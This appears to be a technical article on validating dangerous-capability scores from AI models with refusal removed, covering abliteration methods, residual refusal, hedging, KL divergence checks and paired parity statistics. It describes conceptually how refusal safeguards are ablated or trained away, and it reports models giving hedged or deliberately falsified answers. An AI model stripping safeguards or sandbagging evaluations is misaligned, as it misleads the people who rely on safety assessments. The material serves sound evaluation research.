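# Validation checks for capability scores from AI models with refusal removed

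## Why a refusal-removed model needs checking before its score counts

A refusal-removed model is a copy of an AI language model that has been altered to stop declining requests. Evaluators make such copies to estimate what the released model (the original model) could do on hazardous tasks if it answered. Developers train most chat models to refuse help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a test built from such requests measures willingness and ability together. A copy that always answered would let evaluators measure ability alone. But the alteration may leave some refusals in place, damage the model, or add something the original lacks. In any of these cases, the copy's score would not reliably show what the original model can do. Validation checks are measurements that evaluators run on the copy to detect these problems.

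### How refusals distort a capability test

Most graders, human or automatic, award marks for content, so a refusal earns the same zero as a wrong answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports a clear example with gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The released version scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form biology questions, because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained the model further, both to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and its score passed the human expert baseline. Few readers would mistake a zero caused by refusing every question for ignorance, but a 30% refusal rate is harder to notice in an average score.

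Refusals also distort comparisons between models. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of one coding model to introduce a specified security flaw into safe code. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, almost never refused, but the largest, with 14 billion, refused every prompt and would have scored zero if tested unedited. With refusal removed, the largest succeeded 88–97% of the time and the smallest 25–48%.

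Underestimating a model's capability matters because low scores influence safety decisions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind typically uses dangerous-capability tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities. On that argument, the model needs no further safeguards. A score lowered by refusals would give the argument false support, and anyone who later bypassed the refusals would have access to the model's full ability. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, accounts for this by including the most advanced versions with limited or no safety mitigations in its definition of a "model" for risk assessment.

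### How refusal removal works

Refusal can be removed by editing a model's weights or by training it further. As a language model processes a prompt, it builds up internal signals, and in many chat models one pattern among those signals, which researchers call a direction, drives refusal. Refusal ablation, which practitioners call abliteration, edits the weights to suppress this pattern without retraining the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) surveys the variants. Some suppress a single direction and some suppress several, while a newer kind doesn't target directions and instead searches for an edit that makes the model process harmful prompts much as it processes harmless ones. Further training gives the model examples of compliance, or rewards for complying, until it stops refusing.

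Developers can also produce a helpful-only model, a version they have trained not to refuse. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only version because the tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance". Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

None of these methods is guaranteed to affect only refusal. Carleo and colleagues point out that recognizing a forbidden request and knowing how to fulfil it depend on overlapping parts of the network, so an edit aimed at the recognition can also damage the knowledge. Further training can change much else in the model as well.

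### Three conditions for trusting the score

The step from the copy's score to the original's capability depends on three conditions:

1. The copy answers the questions.
2. The copy's ability is the same as the original's.
3. The answers the copy gives are the best it can give.

Residual refusal, the share of harmful test prompts that the copy still declines, violates the first condition. Each declined prompt scores zero, which makes the overall score too low. Labeling a model as unguarded does not rule out refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, note that Meta described some models in a cybersecurity evaluation as "without guardrails" although they still refused.

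Removing refusal can change a model's abilities in either direction. Collateral damage, meaning loss or change of abilities that the removal was not meant to touch, usually lowers the score. Carleo and colleagues say they test every edited model before using it because a low success rate could otherwise reflect either a real limit on ability or undetected damage from the edit. Other changes do not look like damage. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had original and refusal-ablated models make 21,600 predictions of whether Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall. The original models refused none of their 10,800 predictions, so the edit had no refusals to remove, but it still changed the decisions. It also made the model from one family less confident and the model from another more confident. It is unclear whether such a shift would change a biology score, but the result shows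 that an edited model can differ from its original on tasks unrelated to refusal.

Scores that are too high result mostly from further training. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains of their retrained gpt-oss partly to the lost refusals and partly to increased biological ability, which they added deliberately. That ability belongs in their score because they were estimating what a determined attacker could build from the released weights, but it would inflate the score for an evaluator who wants to know what the original model can do.

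The score counts only if the answers are the copy's best, and they are not when the copy complies in form only. It may hedge, giving an answer weakened by disclaimers, omissions or vagueness. A hedge loses marks, but a count of refusals misses it. Falsified answers are worse, and Young describes a defence that does not prevent the removal of refusal but makes the model falsify its answers to most hazardous requests. These failures lower the score and can be hard to tell from damage to the model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) put harmless trivia questions to several Llama models and to copies with their refusals removed, and used another AI model to judge the answers. Copies made by further training typically got ratings 10 to 30 percentage points below the original's, although their accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Refusal-ablated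 copies showed no material drop. The ratings fit two explanations, that the retrained copies had lost the ability to write a good answer or that they still had it and did not use it.

### A simple model of the score

A short formula shows how refusals and lost accuracy combine:

observed score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when answering

This assumes that a refusal scores zero and that the model refuses easy and hard questions equally often. Suppose the original model would get 80% of a test right if it answered every question.

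| Model | Refusal rate | Accuracy when answering | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as released | 70% | 80% | 24% |
| Refusal-removed copy | 10% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Original, if it never refused | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The copy's score of 67.5% is much closer to the true figure than the original's, but it is still 12.5 points too low. The copy's remaining refusals account for 8 of those points (a tenth of the 80 it could have scored). Its 5-point loss of accuracy accounts for the other 4.5, because it affects only the nine-tenths of questions that the copy answers. An evaluator who sees only the 67.5% cannot tell how much each problem contributed, because a copy that never refused and had an accuracy of 67.5% would get the same score, as would an undamaged copy that refused about 16% of the time.

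Counting the refusals corrects only part of the error. Dividing 67.5% by 0.9 gives 75%, the copy's accuracy on the questions it answered, but the evaluator needs separate evidence to learn that the original's accuracy is 80%. Errors can also cancel. If further training had raised the copy's accuracy to 89%, it would have scored almost exactly 80% with 10% refusals, matching the original only because the two errors offset each other.

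The same division can be done without the copy: dividing the original's 24% score by the 30% of questions it answered gives 80%. This works only if the questions it refuses are no harder than the ones it answers. Suppose instead that it would get 95% right on the questions it answers and about 74% on those it refuses. Its true accuracy is still 80%, but it scores 28.5%, and the division gives 95%. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, addresses a similar problem. It does not interpret the severity of a model's harmful answers on its own, because that figure covers only the questions the model chose to answer. It always pairs severity with the rate at which the model fails to comply.

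The best available evidence on whether refusal is unrelated to difficulty comes from Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They removed the answer options from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and ran each resulting open-ended question eight or ten times on two small models. The models got the multiple-choice version right about as often for questions they refused in open-ended form as for questions they never refused, and the correlation between refusal and multiple-choice accuracy was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for the formula, but there is a large reservation. Picking one of four letters is a different task from writing out an answer, and the models almost never refused a multiple-choice question. The result is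 therefore better evidence of how much the models know about the refused subjects than of how hard the refused questions are to answer in full.

Dombrowski and colleagues similarly multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by the rate at which it complies with a separate set of open-ended harmful requests, and use the result as a proxy for its "effective dangerous capabilities". The two factors come from different questions, so the product is not a score on any actual test. They acknowledge that it may be too high if a model answers dangerous questions less well than the benign ones in WMDP.

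Removing refusals does not always raise a score as much as the arithmetic predicts. Bowen and colleagues used further training to cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on 39 open-ended chemistry questions from 80% to 8%. If its accuracy when answering had stayed the same, its score would have risen more than fourfold, but it fell from 18% to 15%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions barely changed, from 54% to 52%. Damage to the model or a lack of detail in its answers could explain the low open-ended score, but the grading was certainly part of the problem. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, was recorded as refusing 84% of the questions and getting 18% right before its refusals were removed, which is impossible if refusals score zero. Bowen and colleagues put more trust in the multiple-choice results, but anyone who had only the open-ended scores could have concluded that removing refusals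 revealed no extra ability.

### Comparing the copy with a model that does not answer

The original model declines hazardous questions, so evaluators can't directly measure how well it could answer them and use a copy with refusal removed to estimate this. For the same reason, most comparisons between the copy and the original have to use harmless questions, which both will answer. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are a partial exception because they let evaluators see what the original knows about a hazardous subject, though not what it could write or do with that knowledge.

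Bowen and colleagues' proposed definition of a "pre-mitigation model" reflects this limit. Their 2025 proposal asks AI companies to report tests of each model both with and without its safety measures. The version without them must not refuse any query, and it should have "similar or greater capabilities" compared with the safety-trained version in uncontroversial domains where no refusals occur. Ideally, it would show the model's full capabilities.

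The phrase about domains without refusals limits the requirement to areas where evaluators can test it. A copy could meet it and still be weaker on hazardous questions, since damage may cluster near the subjects that the original refuses. The words "or greater" also allow a copy that is more capable than the original. That suits a proposal about the worst an adversary could do, and Bowen and colleagues accordingly treat test results as lower bounds, because better prompting or tools might draw out more capability. But the copy's score is a lower bound for the original only if making the copy added no capability. Evaluators who want to measure the original's own capability need a copy that is neither weaker nor stronger.

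### Which check tests which condition

Evaluators can audit the copy for remaining refusals by checking whether it answers prompts. They don't need to compare it with the original model, so they can run the audit directly on hazardous prompts.

Two checks, both using harmless material, test whether the copy's ability is unchanged. A divergence check measures how much the copy's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) differ from the original's. It detects changes of every kind, including changes of style that don't lower a score. A parity check compares the two models' scores on harmless benchmarks, so it detects the gains and losses that a benchmark can measure. Neither check replaces the other. Young found that capping divergence at the first token of the answer did not limit how much capability the model lost.

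Evaluators test whether the answers are the copy's best by looking for hedges and then grading what remains for accuracy and usefulness. They can run this check directly on the hazardous questions if they have graders who know the right answers. A damaged copy and a hedging copy can write equally bad answers, so a poor grade is not enough to identify the cause. If the copy scores clearly worse than the original model on harmless benchmarks, damage is the more likely explanation, but similar scores would not rule it out.

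## Measuring divergence from the original on harmless prompts

At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A divergence check compares these probabilities in the original and the refusal-removed model. If the edit changed only refusal, the probabilities would match on harmless prompts. The check needs no answer key and very little computing time, but it registers changes that don't matter, such as opening with "Sure" instead of "Certainly".

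### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in the text, let P(x) be the probability that the original gives to token x, and Q(x) the probability that the edited model gives it. The divergence from the original to the edited model is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

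Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Token | Original | Edited | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = +0.108 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0 |
| Total | | | 0.027 nats |

The total can be read as an average over the tokens the original would produce. On a geometric average, a divergence of 0.027 means the edited model gives those tokens about 3% less probability than the original does, and a divergence of 0.1 means about 10% less.

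The direction of the KL divergence matters because the formula weights each token by the original model's probability. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the original gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the edit lowers the second to 0.001, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the edit instead raises a token from 0.001 to 0.1, the divergence is only 0.10 nats. KL measured from original to edited therefore reacts more strongly when the edited model stops producing tokens the original would have produced than when it starts producing new ones. That suits an evaluator who is mainly worried about damage. Measuring from edited to original would swap the two figures, so a KL value is hard to interpret without a stated direction.

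### Running the check

Evaluators run both models on a set of harmless prompts, typically a hundred or a few hundred, and average the divergence across prompts.

The prompts have to be harmless because the edited model is supposed to behave differently from the original on harmful ones. Borderline prompts complicate this because chat models sometimes refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Of the 350 harmless prompts Young used, 250 came from the safe half of the XSTest test set, which consists of such questions. After editing, refusals on the 350 prompts fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 main edited models. Wherever the original had refused and the edited model answered, the two diverged as intended. Divergence on a set like this therefore mixes intended and unintended changes, which evaluators can separate by setting aside the prompts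 that the original refused.

It is also best to measure divergence on held-out prompts, which were not used to make or select the copy. Software for removing refusal often tries many versions of an edit and keeps one with low divergence on a fixed set of prompts. The chosen version will tend to look slightly closer to the original on those prompts than it really is.

Both models need the same chat template (the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins), system prompt and reasoning setting. Any mismatch changes the predictions and would be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The choice of ordinary prompts also affects the result. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* is a practitioner's comparison of 23 published variants of a small Google model, most of them refusal-ablated. For ten variants, it compares the developer's published KL figure with its own measurement. Eight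 of the published figures were 2.8 to 5.9 times as high as the measured ones. The comparison attributes this to the developers using different prompts from the same dataset, although it also suggests differences in hardware. The other two published figures differed from the measurements by factors of 33 and 89, in opposite directions. KL values from different sources are not comparable unless the prompts and the method match.

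A mean can hide large differences between prompts, so the median and the worst cases should be reported with it. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers 12 variants of a larger model in the same family, one of which had a mean KL of 0.843 and a median of 0.084. Over the 100 prompts measured, its divergences add up to about 84 nats. The half of the prompts at or below the median contributed at most about 4 of those, so the other half contributed at least 80. This variant was therefore moderately close to the original on most prompts but very different on some. Another variant had a mean 20 times its median. The quickest way to find out whether the copy has lost a skill, stopped refusing a borderline request or merely changed its opening phrase is to read the prompts with the largest divergence and both models' answers to them.

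### First token or whole answer

The version of the check that takes the least compute is first-token KL. Each model reads the prompt, and evaluators compare the two models' probability distributions for the first token of the answer, so neither model has to generate any text. Abliterlitics used 11 minutes of GPU time to measure first-token KL for all 23 variants and the original, compared with about 28 hours for the benchmarks.

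To measure divergence further into the answer, evaluators use teacher forcing, which means giving both models the same text and comparing their predictions at each position. If each model wrote its own answer, the two texts would soon differ, and later predictions would be based on different text. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, used a version of this check that covers the first 50 tokens of the answer on 100 harmless prompts.

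Petrov also saved memory by keeping only the 100 most probable tokens at each position. Vocabularies are large (262,144 tokens in Gemma 4), and some software reports only the top few probabilities. The result then depends on how evaluators treat the remaining tokens. If evaluators keep only token A in the three-token example and pool B and C into a single "everything else" category, the divergence is 0.022 nats, a little below the true 0.027. Pooling can lower the figure but never raise it. Dropping B and C instead gives 0.108 nats, four times the true value. With other numbers, dropping tokens can give a negative result, which is impossible for a real KL divergence.

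Measuring divergence over the full vocabulary can fail because some tokens have a probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For this reason, the first run of the 12B comparison by Abliterlitics returned an undefined value for all 12 variants. Setting a minimum for the log-probabilities fixed the problem.

Young's measure for whole answers, teacher-forced divergence, is simpler than any of these. The original model answers each prompt greedily, always choosing its most probable token. Both models then score that answer, and the measure is the average gap per token:

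teacher-forced divergence = average of [ln P(token) − ln Q(token)]

This is a gap in log-probability for the token the original chose, not a full KL divergence, which covers every possible next token. In the three-token example, the original would choose A, and the gap is ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154 nats, while the KL is 0.027. Unlike KL, the gap can be negative. If the edited model gave the three tokens 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the KL would be 0.045 but the gap would be −0.134, because the edited model would give A a higher probability than the original did. Over a long answer, positive and negative gaps can offset each other, so a figure near zero does not prove that nothing changed. If the original sampled its answers from its own distribution instead of always taking the top token, the average gap would estimate the full KL. The greedy version is convenient because it needs only one probability per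 token from each model.

### How small differences add up

Divergence adds up across tokens. If a copy diverges from its original by 0.05 nats at every token, the total over a 500-token answer is 25 nats, even though 0.05 nats would look reassuring for the first token. The copy would then typically be about 70 billion times less likely than the original to write the original's exact answer.

That number sounds worse than it is, because most questions have many equally good answers, and a copy that writes "begin" where the original writes "start" accumulates divergence without getting anything wrong. But it does show how much an answer can really change even when the per-token figure is small. A first-token measurement doesn't even establish a per-token figure, since the first token is often a stock opening such as "The" or "Here", which two models can share even if the rest of their answers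 differ.

One of Young's edited copies of Gemma-4-31B had a first-token KL of 0.085 when Young selected it, but its teacher-forced divergence, averaged over answers of about 400 tokens, was 0.279 nats per token, or more than 100 nats per answer. The original model gave its own answers an average log-probability of −0.110 per token, which means it assigned most tokens a probability close to 1. The edited copy's average for the same tokens was −0.389.

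### Does divergence predict lost ability?

Young provides the best evidence on this question, from a study with a different main aim. The study asked whether refusal has become harder to remove from newer models, and found no uniform trend. To answer that, Young needed many edited models with the same measurements on each. The study covers five pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of an earlier and a later release:

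| Pair | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
| OLMo | OLMo-2-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
| Mistral Small | Mistral-Small-2409 | Mistral-Small-3.2 |
| Small Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B |

Young applied four methods of refusal ablation to every model and a fifth to the small pair, producing 42 edited models. For each model and method, software tried 100 versions of the edit. Young kept the version with the fewest refusals among those with a first-token KL of at most 0.1 on 100 harmless prompts.

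Young then evaluated the selected models using measurements that had not been used to select them. These were teacher-forced divergence on the 350 held-out harmless prompts and scores on five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions), and HumanEval and MBPP (both programming). An edited model's capability change is its average score on the five benchmarks minus the average score of the original model it was made from.

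The analysis of divergence and capability covers 56 edited models, including ten repeat runs and four control edits. Young used a rank correlation, which is zero when the models' order on one measure is unrelated to their order on the other. The correlation with capability change was −0.03 for first-token KL (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24) and −0.48 for teacher-forced divergence (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24). Models that had moved further from the original over whole answers tended to lose more ability, but there was no detectable relationship between first-token divergence and capability change.

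Young had already excluded every version with a first-token KL above 0.1, so the first correlation applies only to models within that cap. It doesn't show that a model at 1.0 is as likely to keep its capabilities as one at 0.01. Most of the capability changes were also small. Among the 42 main models they ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and Young regards differences of one or two points on a benchmark as noise. Such noise weakens any correlation, so the link with teacher-forced divergence may be stronger than −0.48 suggests. However, the same noise affected the comparison with first-token KL, which showed no correlation.

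The worst loss in the study came from a control edit that was well within the cap. For this edit, Young adjusted a direction-based method to allow for a feature of the Gemma and OLMo architectures. On Gemma-4-31B, the adjusted edit had a first-token KL of 0.061, and the model lost 21.4 points of mean capability. HumanEval fell by 53.0 points, MBPP by 33.6, IFEval by 10.4 and MMLU-Pro by 9.7. The mean implies that GSM8K changed by less than a point, so the length of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. The same method without the adjustment had a slightly higher first-token KL, 0.069, but lowered mean capability by only half a point. An evaluator choosing between the two by first-token KL would have picked the more damaging one, whereas teacher-forced divergence ranked them correctly. The second-largest loss, 8.1 points on OLMo-2-32B, also came from an adjusted edit within the cap.

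Teacher-forced divergence is the better guide of the two, but individual models depart widely from the trend. A copy of Gemma-4-31B diverged most among the 42 main models, at 0.279 nats per token, yet its mean score fell by only about 2 points. A copy of Gemma-2-27B diverged by 0.161 and scored slightly higher than its original. The mean score fell most, by 4.2 points, in a copy of OLMo-2-32B that diverged by only 0.055 and lost 13.2 points on MBPP. Young also tested eight refusal-ablated models published by others. Four of them refused less than Young's best copy of the same original and diverged more, at 0.085 to 0.151 nats per token, but their mean capability stayed within a point of the original's. A correlation of −0.48 is useful for deciding which copies to examine first, but it is too weak to predict how much a copy's score will fall from its divergence.

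### Published variants of Gemma 4

The two Abliterlitics comparisons add cases that Young's cap excluded. They are weaker evidence than a designed experiment because they are practitioner reports on models that other people had made and published, chosen by popularity and recency. But they cover a much wider range of divergence, and the larger edits did real damage. In the 12B comparison, first-token KL ran from 0.05 to 2.3, and the variant with the highest KL lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro. Across all 12 variants, the rank correlation between KL and MMLU-Pro loss is about 0.7, calculated from the published table, so first-token KL is informative about capability loss over a range this wide.

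Among variants with similar KL, the losses still varied greatly, as they did for Young.

| Comparison | First-token KL | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, Gemma-4-31B | 0.069 | −0.5 | Mean of five benchmarks |
| | 0.061 | −21.4 | |
| Abliterlitics, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.054 | −0.5 | MMLU-Pro |
| | 0.052 | −11.2 | |
| Abliterlitics, Gemma 4 12B | 0.193 | −0.2 | MMLU-Pro |
| | 0.181 | −6.2 | |

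In each of these pairs, the model with the lower divergence lost more capability. The pairs are the most striking ones and not a fair sample, but one such case is enough to show that low first-token KL doesn't guarantee preserved capability.

The E4B comparison also suggests that the first token is most misleading for models that have had extensive further training. Abliterlitics concludes that damage becomes visible only once KL passes about 0.3. However, four variants trained extensively for purposes such as role play or imitating another model's reasoning lost between 2.8 and 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro at KL values of only 0.02 to 0.07. The conclusion is roughly true of the other variants. Two with a KL between 0.2 and 0.3 lost less than a point (one was edited to make it less noncommittal, the other to do that and remove refusal as well), and the losses of 10 points or more came at 0.9 and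 above. The four exceptions may have occurred because this kind of training changes how a model works through a problem without much changing how it begins an answer. None of the four was trained simply to stop refusing, so the result may not carry over to models that were. Even so, an evaluator whose refusal-removed model comes from further training has particular reason to measure whole answers.

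A very low divergence can also mean that the edit failed to reduce refusal. One E4B variant, published as uncensored, had a KL of 0.0017, among the lowest in the comparison, but complied with 30.8% of the harmful test requests, the same share as the original. Young had a similar failure with one edit of Gemma-4-31B, which diverged by 0.093 at the first token and refused slightly more often than the original. Divergence has to be read together with residual refusal, because an unedited model would have a divergence of zero.

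### The noise floor

Two copies of the same model can give different predictions even if neither has been edited. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, shifts the predictions. So does converting the weights to a less precise number format, or running the model with different software or on a different type of processor. An evaluator who compares a quantised, edited copy with the full-precision original therefore measures the effect of quantisation along with the effect of the edit.

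Young found a large effect of this kind by accident. Gemma-2 caps certain internal values called attention scores. When the software saved the five edited copies of Gemma-2-27B, it left out the setting that selects code which applies this cap. The reloaded copies had a first-token KL of 0.40 to 0.49. When Young restored the setting without changing the weights, the KL fell to between 0.07 and 0.11. So roughly three-quarters or more of the apparent divergence came from one missing line in a configuration file. The benchmark scores and teacher-forced divergences were unaffected because Young had computed them with other software that always applies the cap.

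The remedy is to measure an unedited copy as well. Evaluators save, convert and reload the original model exactly as they do the edited one, then compute the copy's divergence from the original. The result should be close to zero, and its measured value is the noise floor. If the edited model's divergence is near that level, it is not evidence that the edit had an effect. In Young's case, an unedited Gemma-2 put through the same steps would have shown a large divergence and exposed the fault.

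Other errors come from the original model's predictions. In an early run of the E4B comparison, Abliterlitics reused predictions it had stored months before, although the software had since changed. As a result, a variant whose KL should have been about 0.002 came out at 1.2. Measuring an unedited copy also catches this mistake if evaluators compare it with the same stored predictions.

When nothing goes wrong, repeated measurements of the same model can differ very little. Young measured the first-token KL of 46 edited models again after saving them in their final form, and the median change was 0.0003. For the ten small models, which stayed on one type of processor, no value changed by more than 0.0015. The largest change, from 0.062 to 0.098, was in a model whose edit the software had to recompute on different hardware during saving. Four models that had been under the 0.1 cap at selection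 were slightly over it on the second measurement. Differences in the third decimal place therefore mean little, and a model just below a cap can't be distinguished from one just above it.

Saving a model at low precision can also erase a small edit. The 12B comparison by Abliterlitics includes two variants made by light further training, which changed the weights only slightly. Their developer merged these changes into the model and saved it in BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding erased most of the changes, so Abliterlitics expected the saved file to behave almost like the original. For its tests, Abliterlitics instead kept the changes in a separate, more precise file and applied them while the model was running. The KL values it reports, 0.049 and 0.151, describe the variants in that form, not the merged files that a user would download.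 Evaluators need to measure divergence on the same file they use for the capability test, loaded in the same way.

Comparing a quantised edited copy with an equally quantised original shows what the edit did. Subtracting the noise floor from the edited model's figure does not isolate this effect, because KL divergences from separate causes do not simply add. The comparison with the full-precision original is still useful because any ability lost to quantisation will lower the copy's test score, even if the edit did no damage.

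## Testing parity on harmless benchmarks

A parity check compares the scores of the original model and the refusal-removed model on the same harmless test. It measures ability more directly than divergence does, but it needs an answer key and much more computing time.

### Comparing the models item by item

The two runs should differ only in the edit. As in a divergence check, both must use the same chat template, system prompt, numerical precision and reasoning mode. They must also use the same questions, worked examples, token limit and decoding settings (the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities).

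Both models' answers also have to be graded the same way. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the same model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh mainly studies whether quantised models match their originals, which raises the same statistical problem as refusal removal. In some public leaderboard records, Singh found that the quantised model and its original had not answered the same questions.

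As with divergence, evaluators should set aside any question that the original refuses. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, includes virology and computer security, so refusals are possible even on a benchmark considered harmless. If the original refuses a question and the copy answers it correctly, the copy appears to have gained ability, which can hide a real loss on other questions.

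Each remaining item then has one of four outcomes. Suppose the test has 500 items:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 330 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 120 |

The original scores 72.0% and the edited model 70.0%. The edited model has lost 30 items and gained 20, a change of −2.0 points. The uncertainty in that change depends almost entirely on the 50 items where the models disagree:

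standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

With n = 500, this gives a standard error of 1.41 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −4.8 to +0.8.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this paired analysis because models tend to get the same questions wrong, and pairing cancels that shared variation. If evaluators had only the two percentages and treated the runs as independent, the interval would be about −7.6 to +3.6, twice as wide. They would need four times as many questions to match the paired interval's width.

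Two complications can make the simple formula misleading. First, some benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, so the answers are not independent. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error of a model's score tripled. Second, answers are sampled randomly, so the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several sampled answers to each question before comparing the models. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. The parity check should use the same settings as the hazardous test it is meant to support.

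### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

The interval from −4.8 to +0.8 includes zero, and McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers, gives a p-value of about 0.20. The data are still compatible with a loss of 4 points, though many reports would say only that the edit caused no significant loss.

This mistake is easier to make with a smaller test. If the edited model lost 3 items and gained 2 out of 50, the change would again be −2.0 points, but the interval would run from about −10.7 to +6.7. That result would be even further from significance, but it couldn't rule out a loss of 10 points.

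To claim parity, evaluators first agree on a parity margin, the largest score difference they will treat as no difference. They then run an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the models differ by at least the margin. Evaluators may claim parity only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions. The usual version is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which the models pass if the 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. In the example, the 90% interval is about −4.3 to +0.3, which shows parity within 5 points but not within 2. The 95% interval gives the same results.

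Differences in both directions matter because a copy that is stronger than the original would overstate the original's capability. The evaluator also has to set the margin before seeing the results, since one who had already seen the −4.3 could announce a margin of 4.5 and pass. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

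### How many items a parity claim needs

In the example the models disagree on 10% of items. At that rate, narrowing the 95% interval to ±1 point takes about 3,800 items. This still isn't enough to show parity within 1 point reliably, because the observed difference would have to be almost exactly zero. Two equally able models would pass the test only about one time in four. To give them an 80% chance of passing, evaluators need

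n = 8.56 × disagreement rate / margin²

If the two models disagree on 10% of items, showing parity takes about 340 items for a margin of 5 points, 2,100 for 2 points and 8,600 for 1 point. A real difference between the models leaves less of the margin, so more items are needed. If the copy is truly 1 point worse, showing parity within 2 points takes nearly three times as many items as it would if the models were equally able.

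Singh provides planning figures for common benchmarks, based on disagreement rates in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Singh's formula uses 6.18 where the one above uses 8.56. The smaller number is correct when the estimate can miss the margin on one side only. If the true difference is zero, the estimate can miss on either side, so Singh's planning figures give about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%. The table shows the figures from both formulas for a margin of 2 points and a typical disagreement rate.

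| Benchmark | Singh's count | Items for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU-Pro | 827 | about 1,150 |
| IFEval | 800 | about 1,110 |
| GPQA | 749 | about 1,040 |

Some of these benchmarks are too small to support narrow parity claims. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, IFEval has 541 prompts, and GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of a graduate-level science test, has 198 questions. A single run of GPQA Diamond is probably not enough to support a claim of parity within 2 points. The rates of changed answers come from compressed models, and refusal ablation may change more answers or fewer. A pilot run on the pair of models being compared gives a better estimate for planning.

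### Equal scores can hide many changed answers

Many answers can change even when the score barely moves. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared quantised chat models with their originals on seven tasks. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. In Singh's collection, 145 compressed models had exactly the same score as their originals on a given test, but 128 of them got a different set of items right. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test, the compressed model missed 34 items that the original had got right and got 34 right that the original had missed.

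Gains roughly balance losses even though three of the four options on each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence. When a model is right, its top-scoring option usually leads the runner-up by a wide margin, so a small disturbance rarely changes the answer. Wrong answers tend to have narrow leads and change more often. In one 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become correct, which produces the gains.

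This also helps explain why divergence is a poor guide to lost ability. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence, measured over the answer options, and the share of answers that switched. But changes in score depend on how many answers switched from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Nikolić and colleagues, that KL tracks the amount of disagreement but not its direction.

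Gains and losses that cancel out don't directly harm an evaluator who wants only an average score, but they may not cancel out within every subject. A copy with refusal removed could answer more history questions correctly but fewer biology questions, and the biology losses would matter for a biological weapons test. Reporting gains and losses separately for each subject shows this, although each subject has fewer questions and therefore a wider confidence interval.

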